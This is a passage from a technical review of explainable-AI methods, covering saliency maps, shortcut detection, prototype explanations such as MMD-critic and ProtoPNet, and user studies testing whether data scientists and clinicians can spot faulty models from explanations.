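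*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on it, failed these tests. Guided backpropagation produces sharp, attractive maps by passing only positive signals back through the network.

Later work disputes how much failing a sanity check proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the data. If an image contains one object on a plain background, a random network and a trained one may both produce maps of that object. The paper therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. With these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depend on how the tester randomises the weights.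 In its tests, the methods that do not modify the slopes, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, were sensitive to randomisation.

If the test fails, a validator has good reason to try another method or a harder version of the test. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network's weights, not that it can reveal a shortcut.

### Looking for a shortcut that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who does not know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each case they added one of three cues to the training images of a single class:

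- a small hospital tag
- a pair of vertical stripes
- a blurred background, which they treat as invisible to a viewer.

To confirm that a network relied on the cue, the researchers added the cue to images that lacked it and counted how many predictions switched to the class with the cue. If more than 85% switched, they classed the network as relying on the shortcut. They called a network sound if fewer than 10% switched for each cue and class.

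The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. The first was heat maps from four methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation but not LIME or SHAP. The second was concept activation, in which the user supplies example images of a concept, such as the tag, and the method measures how strongly that concept affects the model's prediction of a class. The third was a ranking of the training images by their influence on a prediction.

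The heat maps usually highlighted the tag when the test image contained it. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, maps for the hand X-rays scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map of the tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur, even though the researchers knew what to look for. Concept activation also detected the tag and the stripes when the user asked about them, but not the blur. The ranking of training images worked for all three cues if the user started from an image that contained the cue.

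Networks that did not rely on a shortcut often produced false alarms. The table shows how closely the heat maps matched the ideal map of the tag, and the range across the four methods.

| Images with the tag | Network that relies on the tag | Sound network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog photographs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

For dogs, the maps barely distinguished the two networks. Some of these alarms may reflect a real but small effect, since a sound network might react slightly to a tag without changing its decision. But a validator who saw the maps would probably reject both networks. Concept activation gave fewer false alarms.

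To imitate an unknown cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on images without the cue. They conclude that the explanations were too similar to serve as a warning. Their results support this clearly for concept activation, but less clearly for heat maps. Three of the four heat map methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39 for similarity on the hand X-rays, which is weak by the paper's guide, so the maps did differ. But a validator with a single network has no sound copy to compare it with and would not know which differences to worry about.

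This setup is also harder than some real cases. If a tag appears on every X-ray of one class, a validator who looks at that class will see it. Markers were common and easy to see in the COVID-19 images, which helps explain why heat maps worked there.

### The blinded user study

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

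| Explanation | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and concept activation scores rejected the faulty classifier. Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty classifier's median rating from 4 to 3. The sound classifier's median stayed at 4 with heat maps and concept activation, so these explanations seem to have made people somewhat more cautious about the faulty classifier specifically. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so a validator who gives that rating is undecided and has not found the fault.

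*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to score any kind of explanation on this task. A high score would show that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but people may still not notice it.

### Newer methods for finding shortcuts

One problem with heat maps is that somebody has to look at many of them. Janizek told the Allen School that a system may seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds that shortcuts can be rare or appear in different places in different images. Its method divides each image into segments and records each segment's average attribution in a table, so that a validator can search for patterns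 across the data set.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an older method, SpRAy, which sorts heat maps into clusters. If a network uses a marker for some images and the lungs for others, the two groups of maps may form separate clusters. A validator can inspect a few maps from each, but still has to recognise that one cluster is suspicious.

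Models can also rely on cues that people cannot see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes networks that used the patient's sex and race when detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The researchers found this by comparing heat maps for the disease with heat maps for sex and race. This method can reveal an invisible shortcut only if someone suspects the attribute and has labels for it.

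*RoentMod* (2025) looks for shortcuts by synthetically modifying chest X-rays, much as DeGrave and colleagues did with generated images. These methods make the search easier, especially if a validator already suspects a shortcut. They do not overturn the result of the 2022 user study, because none of this evidence shows people finding an unknown and invisible cue without a hint.

### Whether heat maps reveal individual errors

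A hospital could also use heat maps after installing a model, to flag wrong predictions. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from a US hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false.

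For each reported finding, they measured how strongly the attribution was concentrated in the chest, relative to the chest's share of the image. They then calculated how well this score separated correct findings from false ones, using AUC, and compared it with the network's own confidence. These are the results for one of the networks, with maps from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights image regions using the network's last layers:

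| | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration in the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Network's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The maps were no better than guessing at the first two sites. They did better in Hanoi, but largely because the network predicted a different mix of findings there. LIME and SHAP followed the same pattern, with scores of 0.496 and 0.454 at the training hospital and 0.600 and 0.556 in Hanoi. Adding the Grad-CAM score to a confidence check set up at the training hospital never raised the check's AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the check worse.

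The Grad-CAM maps had passed the weight-randomisation test, so they depended on what the networks had learned. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false finding also rests on strong evidence, usually inside the chest. Their score is crude because it doesn't distinguish a tumour from a rib, and they did not ask radiologists to read the maps. The study is therefore good evidence against this type of automatic check, but it does not test whether a validator could spot a marker that the network uses throughout.

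### Testing for a shortcut directly

A validator can also test for shortcuts without any attributions. The main options need different amounts of prior suspicion.

| Test | What the validator needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside data | Labelled images from elsewhere | Shortcuts that also work there |
| Masking a region | A region that should not matter | Cues in the part left visible |
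| Inserting a cue | A specific suspicion | Any cue that nobody thought to try |

Testing a model on outside data requires the least prior suspicion of a particular shortcut, but a poor result can have causes other than shortcuts. At Stanford, one of Chapagai and colleagues' networks detected only 0.8% of cases of fluid in the lungs, compared with 42.4% at the training hospital, yet its AUC for this finding was above 0.82. The network could still rank the patients, but the threshold set at the training hospital did not fit its outputs at Stanford. A new threshold could fix that without retraining. A poorly fitting threshold cannot explain the COVID-19 result, which was measured by AUC, because AUC does not depend on a threshold.

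Masking, or blacking out part of an image, can show that a network relies on the wrong region, even if the validator does not know which cue it uses. Sophie Crawford Haynes used this test on COVID-19 networks. Those pretrained on ordinary photographs relied more on areas outside the lungs than those pretrained on other chest X-rays, and their performance dropped more on new data sets. However, a blacked-out region is unusual, so the mask itself may cause part of any change in the output.

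Inserting a cue into images is the clearest way to test whether a model relies on it. DeGrave and colleagues' comparison with random patches is important because almost any alteration changes the output a little. The test also works for cues that heat maps cannot show. Adebayo and colleagues' heat maps did not show the networks' reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it, but blurring the background of new images confirmed it.

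## Prototype explanations for bird photographs and fetal ultrasound

Unlike a heat map, a prototype explanation compares the input with an example. It might show that a bird's head resembles the head in a particular training photograph. Some methods choose prototypes after training, and others build them into the network.

### Choosing prototypes and criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) proposed MMD-critic in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*. The method chooses prototypes from a data set together with "criticisms", examples that the prototypes represent badly. Kim and colleagues argue that people tend to over-generalise from typical examples and so need to see the exceptions too.

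The method needs a measure of the similarity between two examples, called a kernel. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

which is 1 for identical examples and approaches 0 as they get further apart. The number γ sets how quickly it falls. The prototypes should be distributed like the data, so MMD-critic looks for those with the smallest squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity between two data rows) − 2 × (average similarity between a data row and a prototype) + (average similarity between two prototypes)

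The first term is the same for any choice of prototypes. The second favours prototypes that are close to many rows, and the third penalises prototypes that duplicate each other. To find the criticisms, the method calculates a "witness" value for each row x:

witness(x) = (average similarity of x to the data) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

The steps are:

1. Choose how many prototypes and criticisms to show.
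2. Add prototypes one at a time, each time taking the row that gives the smallest MMD².
3. Calculate the witness value of every remaining row.
4. Add criticisms one at a time, preferring rows that have large witness values, positive or negative, and differ from the criticisms already chosen.

### The faulty loan model

If MMD-critic chooses two prototypes from the loan data, one will be an applicant with neither problem and the other an applicant with both, because each group contains 45% of applicants. The faulty model gives these two applicants risks of 10% and 50%, the same as the plain model does, so checking the prototypes doesn't reveal the fault.

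For the criticisms, suppose two applicants have a similarity of 1 if both features match, 0.5 if one does and 0.25 if neither does. An applicant with missed payments and low debt has an average similarity of 0.5125 to all applicants and 0.5 to the prototypes. The witness value is the difference, +0.0125, which is positive because the prototypes underrepresent this group. The value is −0.0125 in the two large groups, which the prototypes slightly overrepresent.

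MMD-critic ignores the sign, so all the applicants tie, and a single criticism might be a typical applicant. But the method avoids choosing similar criticisms, so four criticisms would include one from each group. A validator who looked only at positive values would find the two small groups immediately.

| Example | Share of applicants | Plain model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype: neither problem | 45% | 10% | 10% |
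| Prototype: both problems | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Criticism: high debt only | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Criticism: missed payments only | 5% | 50% | 90% |

A credit officer who saw the faulty model's predictions for these four people would ask why it predicts a higher risk for the last one than for someone who also has high debt. Every prototype and criticism is a real applicant, so this check, unlike a partial dependence plot, cannot raise a false alarm about a combination of features that nobody has.

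With only two features, however, the rare groups are easy to find. Real credit data can have hundreds of features and many rare groups. MMD-critic chooses criticisms without using the model's predictions, so it could easily miss the group that the model gets wrong.

The result also depends on how many prototypes the analyst asks for. With 20 prototypes, nine from each large group and one from each small group would match the loan data exactly. Every witness value would then be zero, and the mistreated applicants would be represented by a prototype instead of a criticism.

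### Describing the data or the model

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, distinguishes prototypes that describe a data set from those that explain a model, which are easy to confuse. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) shows MMD-critic's output for aeroplanes in CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. Because many of the criticisms are planes on a white background, the 2021 survey concludes that the sky is important for the plane class.

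The criticisms suggest that most planes in the data have sky behind them, but a classifier could still ignore the sky. A validator could check by scoring the classifier separately on planes without sky, a stress test that nobody might have thought of without the criticisms.

Similarity can also be based on the model itself. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) treats two rows as similar if the forest's trees tend to send them to the same leaves. It tested this method on several tables, including German credit data. The criticisms were much more unusual than the prototypes by this measure, and the paper describes them as edge cases that are hard for the model to categorise. Such cases are more useful to a validator than rows that are unusual only in the data.

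### Whether criticisms help people

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo tested MMD-critic on four people. In each question, participants saw six groups of animals, such as different kinds of fox, and chose which group a new image belonged to. They were right 87.5% of the time when they saw prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with randomly chosen images. When they saw all the images, they were right 56% of the time and took longest to answer.

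With so few participants, the gap between 87.5% and 75% could easily be chance. In journal-club slides on the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) also questioned the number of subjects. A later user test in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) found no benefit from MMD-critic's criticisms. Participants scored 53.2% with prototypes alone and 50.6% with criticisms added, each with a margin of error of about 3 points. Neither test involved finding a fault in a model.

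### Generated prototypes for a finished image network

Recent post-hoc methods find prototypes for parts of images. A method called EPIC takes them from real photographs, which a validator may not have if the data are confidential. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, use an image generator instead:

1. Rotate the network's internal features mathematically, so that each new feature responds to one visual property as far as possible. Reverse the rotation in the final layer, so that the predictions stay the same.
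2. For each feature, adjust the generator's prompt until its images activate that feature strongly and the others weakly.
3. For a new photograph, find the features that contribute most to the predicted class, and show the generated images that correspond to them.

The generated images are not training examples, so they are prototypes only in a loose sense. They could also miss the faults that matter most in validation, because the prompts start from the class names and the method penalises them for moving far from those names. For example, a generator prompted with the name of a skin disease may never draw surgical ink, even if the network relies on it.

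### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018; conference version 2019) built prototypes into the classifier itself in *This Looks Like That*. Their network, ProtoPNet, identifies 200 species of bird in a standard collection of photographs known as CUB. Each species has ten prototypes, or 2,000 in total. The network classifies a photograph as follows:

1. Resize the photograph to 224 × 224 pixels and pass it through the early layers of an ordinary image network. The output is a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each described by a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. These are the patch features.
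2. Compare each of the 49 patches with each prototype, which is a list of the same length. If d is the distance between the two lists, the similarity score is log[(d² + 1)/(d² + ε)], where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
3. For each prototype, keep only the highest of the 49 scores.
4. Multiply the 2,000 remaining scores by weights and add them up to get a total for each species. This is the linear layer.

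In an example from Chen, Li and colleagues, the best patch in a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for similarity to a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head, but only 1.447 for similarity to one of a Brewer's sparrow's head. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

In the first of three training stages, the network learns the patch features and the prototypes together. Besides penalising wrong classifications, the training pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of the image's own species and pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other species. The weight connecting each prototype to its own species stays fixed at 1, and the weights connecting it to other species stay fixed at −0.5.

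The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. Without this step, a prototype would be a list of numbers with no corresponding image. The third stage adjusts only the weights of the linear layer.

A prototype explanation shows patches of the new photograph beside the training patches they match, with the similarity score and weight for each match. The model computes its prediction from these scores and weights, whereas LIME only approximates the model. Rerunning the explanation gives the same result because it involves no random sampling.

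### Accuracy and later designs

Chen, Li and colleagues report that ProtoPNet is about as accurate as comparable networks without prototypes. They cropped the photographs to the bird, which makes the task easier and removes much of the background. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) trained ProtoPNet to 84% accuracy on the birds and 90% on a set of car photographs.

Later designs mainly try to make the explanations shorter or clearer. PIP-Net lets species share prototypes and does not allow negative weights, so a prototype can only count in favor of a species. It also encourages each patch to match only one prototype. It shows the ten training patches that match a prototype most strongly, rather than just one, which makes it easier to see what they have in common.

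*ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) uses only the best-matching prototype of each class. Peng and colleagues report that it is about as accurate on birds and cars as the best prototype networks. Its explanations are much shorter, but its comparisons involve the entire image rather than one patch, so a match may be harder to tie to a particular body part. It also omits the projection step, which they found could reduce accuracy.

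### Matches that people cannot see

"This looks like that" suggests that patches the network scores as similar would also look similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, using three ProtoPNets trained to recognise birds. In one experiment, they added noise that people could not see, changing the brightness values by at most 8 on a scale of 255. A prototype of a bird's head had matched the head in the original photograph. With the noise, it matched the bird's stomach even more strongly, although the network still identified the species correctly.

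Someone has to design this noise, so it is unlikely to occur in a hospital. The other experiment is more worrying because its fault could arise by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, a change people barely notice. After training, compressed test photographs of these species matched sensible-looking prototypes. When the researchers supplied the uncompressed versions, the similarity scores fell sharply and accuracy also fell.

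The network had therefore learned to use compression as a shortcut. Its explanations showed birds' heads and wings, but gave no sign that file quality mattered. Medical images from several sources can easily have the same kind of problem, as the early COVID-19 X-rays did. A validator can test for it by recompressing some images and checking whether the scores change.

Hoffmann and colleagues, who do not reject prototype networks, found that varying the training images or adding images with deliberately designed noise made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy.

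### Whether the highlighted patch is the one used

ProtoPNet marks the matching part of a photograph by enlarging the 7 × 7 grid of scores to the size of the image, so that each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. But every layer of an image network combines information from neighbouring areas, so the features in one cell can depend on a much larger part of the photograph. A box around the bird's head may leave out a branch or patch of sky that also affected the score.

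*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) reports that Xu-Darme and others criticised this way of drawing the box and suggested tracing the similarity score back to the pixels instead. The paper uses such a method to compare ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and a third network. A simpler check is to apply the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests to the similarity score, first covering everything outside the box and then only the box.

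Researchers seldom test whether prototype explanations are faithful. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed work on medical images up to November 2026 and analysed 101 core papers. Of these, 26 gave explicit explanations based on parts or cases, and only four of those 26 tested faithfulness. They selected many of the core papers for introducing new methods, so the figures do not describe routine use. Still, readers would most expect to find such a test in a paper that introduces an explanation method.

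### When the top prototypes do not settle the decision

An explanation with 2,000 scores is too long to read, so ProtoPNet usually shows only the prototypes with the highest scores. Soria and colleagues show in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* that this can be misleading, using the example of a network with five prototypes and two species of penguin.

| Prototype | Score, first photo | Score, second photo | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
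|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crests | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

For the first photograph, the totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. The top prototype is the royal beak, with a score of 8. The second photograph has the same top prototype with the same score, but its totals are 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts an emperor. The royal beak therefore cannot explain why the predictions differ.

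The explanation of the first photograph becomes sufficient if it also includes the second-highest score, which is 3 for the emperor neck patch. All the other scores must then be between 0 and 3, so even in the worst case the royal total is 95 and the emperor total is 81. The neck patch counts against the prediction, but including it helps because it limits the scores that the explanation leaves out.

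Soria and colleagues calculated how many of the top scores are needed to guarantee the prediction in larger networks. Each network started with ten prototypes per class.

| Images | Prototypes at the start | Scores needed, average | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
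| Birds | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

Showing ten prototypes is therefore usually not enough, except for the digits. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all ProtoPNet explanations of the original type are misleading for these networks. Wrong predictions needed more scores than correct ones, so a very long explanation might be a warning that a prediction is doubtful.

A guarantee, however, has to hold for every possible combination of the remaining scores, including combinations that no photograph would produce. Fewer than 239 prototypes may be enough to predict what the network does with real bird photographs. A validator could estimate how many are needed by applying the neighbour test from the lending study to photographs with similar top scores.

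### Colour, shape and texture in one patch

Even when the box is correctly placed and the match is sensible, the explanation does not show what the two patches have in common. Two birds' heads can share a red colour, a pointed crest and a streaked texture. ProtoPNet compares the patches using one distance, which sums the differences over all their numerical features. No single feature has to represent colour or shape, so the score cannot be divided into a part for each.

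The problem is a visual form of feature correlation. If every red head in the training data also has a crest, the network could rely on either property and produce the same matches. The difference would appear only with a photograph of a red-headed bird without a crest. Similarly, a matching patch in a skin-lesion network could reflect the lesion's irregular edge or the colour of the lighting.

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation to each of ProtoPNet's prototypes. LucidPPN, a later network, separates the effect of colour from that of other properties. A validator can also experiment directly, for example by changing a photograph's hue but not its shapes and measuring how far the similarity score falls.

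A prototype can also mix different body parts. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) shows PIP-Net prototypes whose top patches include both throats and heads. PIP-Net's "purity" measures how often the most common body part appears among a prototype's top patches. It was 0.92 with one underlying image network and 0.63 with another, so the choice of network greatly affects how easily people can interpret the prototypes.

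### Finding and removing faults by editing prototypes

Built-in prototypes are useful for validation mainly because they form a finite list. A validator can look at all 2,000 bird prototypes, and a patch of sky or a branch among them would be an obvious warning. Chen, Li and colleagues found prototypes that focused on the background and proposed removing them after training. In medical imaging, Le and colleagues cite studies in which part-based explanations exposed the shortcuts behind a model's poor results on new data.

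Deleting a prototype can be a simple repair because the final layer only adds up weighted scores. Suppose a prototype network for wolves and huskies had a snow prototype with a weight of 1 for "wolf". In a photograph where snow scores 4, deleting the prototype would lower the wolf total by 4 and leave every other contribution unchanged. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model allowed the same kind of repair.

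Deleting one prototype may not remove the fault. Another prototype might show a wolf's paws in snow, and its score could still depend on the snow. Compression is even harder to remove, because it affects every patch and no prototype isolates it. After an edit, the validator has to test the network again, preferably on photographs where the suspected cue is missing or appears with the wrong class.

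Researchers have also used people's comments on prototypes to retrain networks. Michalski and colleagues describe earlier work in which users marked irrelevant areas of images pixel by pixel, which took a lot of effort. In other work, users judged prototypes from a few images each, and researchers applied those judgements to the rest of the data.

Michalski and colleagues' own method splits a prototype that mixes two things. If its patches show both throats and heads, for example, the procedure is:

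1. Copy the prototype, including its weights in the final layer.
2. Sort some of its patches into throats and heads, either by hand or automatically.
3. Train the original on one group and the copy on the other, with the rest of the network fixed.
4. Readjust the final weights of both prototypes.

They report that this makes the prototypes more consistent without reducing accuracy. Clearer prototypes are easier to inspect, but they can still represent shortcuts. Splitting a "wolf or snow" prototype in two would let the validator see the snow, but someone would still have to delete the snow prototype.

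### How people use the explanations

A good match can also make people too willing to believe a prediction. In 2022, Sunnie Kim and others introduced HIVE, a framework for testing visual explanations on people, and found that participants tended to accept wrong predictions when an explanation accompanied them. Schlinge and colleagues mention confirmation bias as one reason prototype networks are not yet reliable enough to assist with decisions. A person who has just read "cardinal" beside two red patches will probably look for similarities rather than differences.

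*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested prototype explanations with nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar. They estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so none of them had been trained to judge age by eye.

The researchers adapted ProtoPNet by dividing pregnancy from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 age ranges, most about two weeks long. The network had 65 prototypes, each of which could count towards several ages. They removed small weights to shorten the explanations. Four prototypes then accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, up from 42%.

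Each clinician assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart:

| Information available | Average error |
|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 days |
| Image and the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Image, estimate and prototype explanation | 14.3 days |

The model's estimates clearly helped (p = 0.008), but the further improvement with explanations was not significant (p = 0.6). Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice could also explain some of the change. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so clinicians would have done better on average by copying its estimates.

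Individual clinicians' results varied widely around the average. With explanations, six clinicians improved, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

Some clinicians' comments suggest why the explanations failed to help. One could not understand why the prototypes came from completely different stages of pregnancy. This mismatch may be a side effect of letting prototypes count towards several ages. Another found that the highlighted areas were often unrelated to the test image. A third, whose error rose by 4.4 days, lost interest in the model and stopped looking at its estimates.

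Explanations slightly increased the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but did not significantly change their trust in the model. They also did not significantly change how often clinicians followed the model when it was more accurate than they were and ignored it when it was less accurate. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also measured how well clinicians estimated age, not whether they could recognise a faulty model, which a validator would need to know.

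## Data scientists and doctors asked to spot faults from explanations

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still fail if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. Researchers have tested for this by giving people faulty data or a faulty model, along with explanations that contained a clue to the fault, and measuring whether the clue helped them find it.

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems that come up in their daily work. They then built these problems into a task and watched eleven data scientists work through it.

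The models used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants used a generalized additive model (GAM), which is a readable type of model. Caruana, who also worked on this study, had used the same type for pneumonia. The other five participants used boosted trees with SHAP plots. The two models were about equally accurate. Everyone received a printed tutorial, explored the data and plots in a notebook, and answered ten questions, six of them about the built-in problems.

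| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours cut into four broad ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Changes over time | A model trained on 1994 data, considered for use today | 10 of 11 |
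| Too few cases | A request to improve the model using 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed about 2.5 problems each, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. The two problems that most people noticed hardly depended on the plots. One question asked outright whether the 1994 model would work on current data, and the other asked for something that most participants recognised as impractical. The other four problems were in the data, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 possible instances. They still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

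### The spike at age 38

Kaur and colleagues imitated badly filled-in missing values by changing the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age in the data. They left the ages of low earners unchanged. An age of 38 therefore became a sign of a high income, and the model's predictions jumped at that age. This shortcut would stop working once someone recorded the ages properly.

The plots described the model correctly, but some participants found reasons to accept the spike. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. A second check was a good idea, but this one used the same corrupted data, so it could only confirm that the model had learned what was there. Counting the people of each age would have been more useful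 because it would have shown too many 38-year-olds.

Several participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular. Two others made little use of them, one because the plots came without interpretation and the other because it was unclear how SHAP calculated its values.

### Plots with the wrong feature names

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. Respondents saw prepared results and could not explore the data themselves. For about half of the respondents, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

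People who saw the rearranged plots were less confident that the model was reasonable. But few mentioned any suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the other respondents did. About two-thirds of all respondents rated it as ready. One person looked at a rearranged plot, explained why someone with a degree, a full-time job and a spouse would have a high income, and concluded that the model made sense.

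Many respondents could not read the plots. When asked what the score axis meant on a global plot, 1.9% described it accurately and 48% did not understand it at all. For local explanations, the figures were 5.6% and 54.6%. Some respondents mistook the scores for the model's predictions. Respondents shown GAM plots answered more factual questions correctly than those shown SHAP plots, and the rearranged names made them more sceptical of the model.

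More experienced respondents were less willing to put the model into use. However, experience correlated only weakly with their confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the model (−0.27).

### Ready-made plots and do-it-yourself analysis

The 2020 study had no group without explanation tools, so it could not show whether the tools helped. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added such a group in an experiment with 119 practitioners, using the same census data, including the false 38-year-olds. Four groups received ready-made plots or an interactive dashboard. People in the comparison group received a boosted-tree model, some code and hints, and had to produce most of the explanations themselves.

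| Group | Average time on the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 19.7 minutes | 59% |
| GAM plots | 3.9 minutes | 44% |
| SHAP plots | 4.6 minutes | 42% |
| Microsoft dashboard, with a GAM | 3.3 minutes | 41% |
| Google dashboard, with SHAP | 4.6 minutes | 42% |

Each question had five possible answers, two of which counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40%. The groups with tools scored barely higher, though they were not guessing at random. They often chose wrong answers that looked obvious on the plot or matched common beliefs about income. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues think that people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough, and that a clear plot makes them stop sooner. The dashboards were meant to encourage exploration, but participants found them tiring to use.

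This result is evidence against relying on ready-made plots, but not against explanations in general, because the comparison group also had importance scores and partial dependence values. That group had to work to interpret them, and read documentation and wrote code far more often than the others. The experiment can't show whether the extra time or the coding made the difference. Participants received a fixed $25 gift card however well they did, so they had less reason to be careful than a validator has.

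### Clinicians and a model that recognised old age

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a larger experiment in the medical journal JAMA. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read case descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible in each case.

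The clinicians judged the first two cases without help, and 73% of these judgements were correct. The next six cases came with a model's predictions, and half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. For the last case, the clinicians received advice from an imaginary colleague. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US health agency's summary, adds that three of each clinician's cases had deliberately biased predictions.

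One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team trained the model to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted features such as bone density, which falls with age, while an example from the sound model highlighted the lung.

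The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73% baseline, in percentage points.

| | Sound model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and heat map | +4.4 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.2 points more accurate than those who did not, which made up for only about a fifth of the accuracy lost. Heat maps also raised accuracy by 1.5 points with the sound model, so there is little sign that they helped clinicians tell the biased models from the sound one. The Hospitalist reports that the loss of accuracy was mainly a loss of specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have.

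### Why the heat maps did not protect the clinicians

Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice that the maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray and to ignore the prediction. To do that, a clinician has to know that the map marks what the model used, which may not be where the disease is. They then have to notice that the map highlights bones, realise that bones are no evidence of pneumonia, and disregard a prediction they have already seen. The accuracy figures do not show which of these steps failed.

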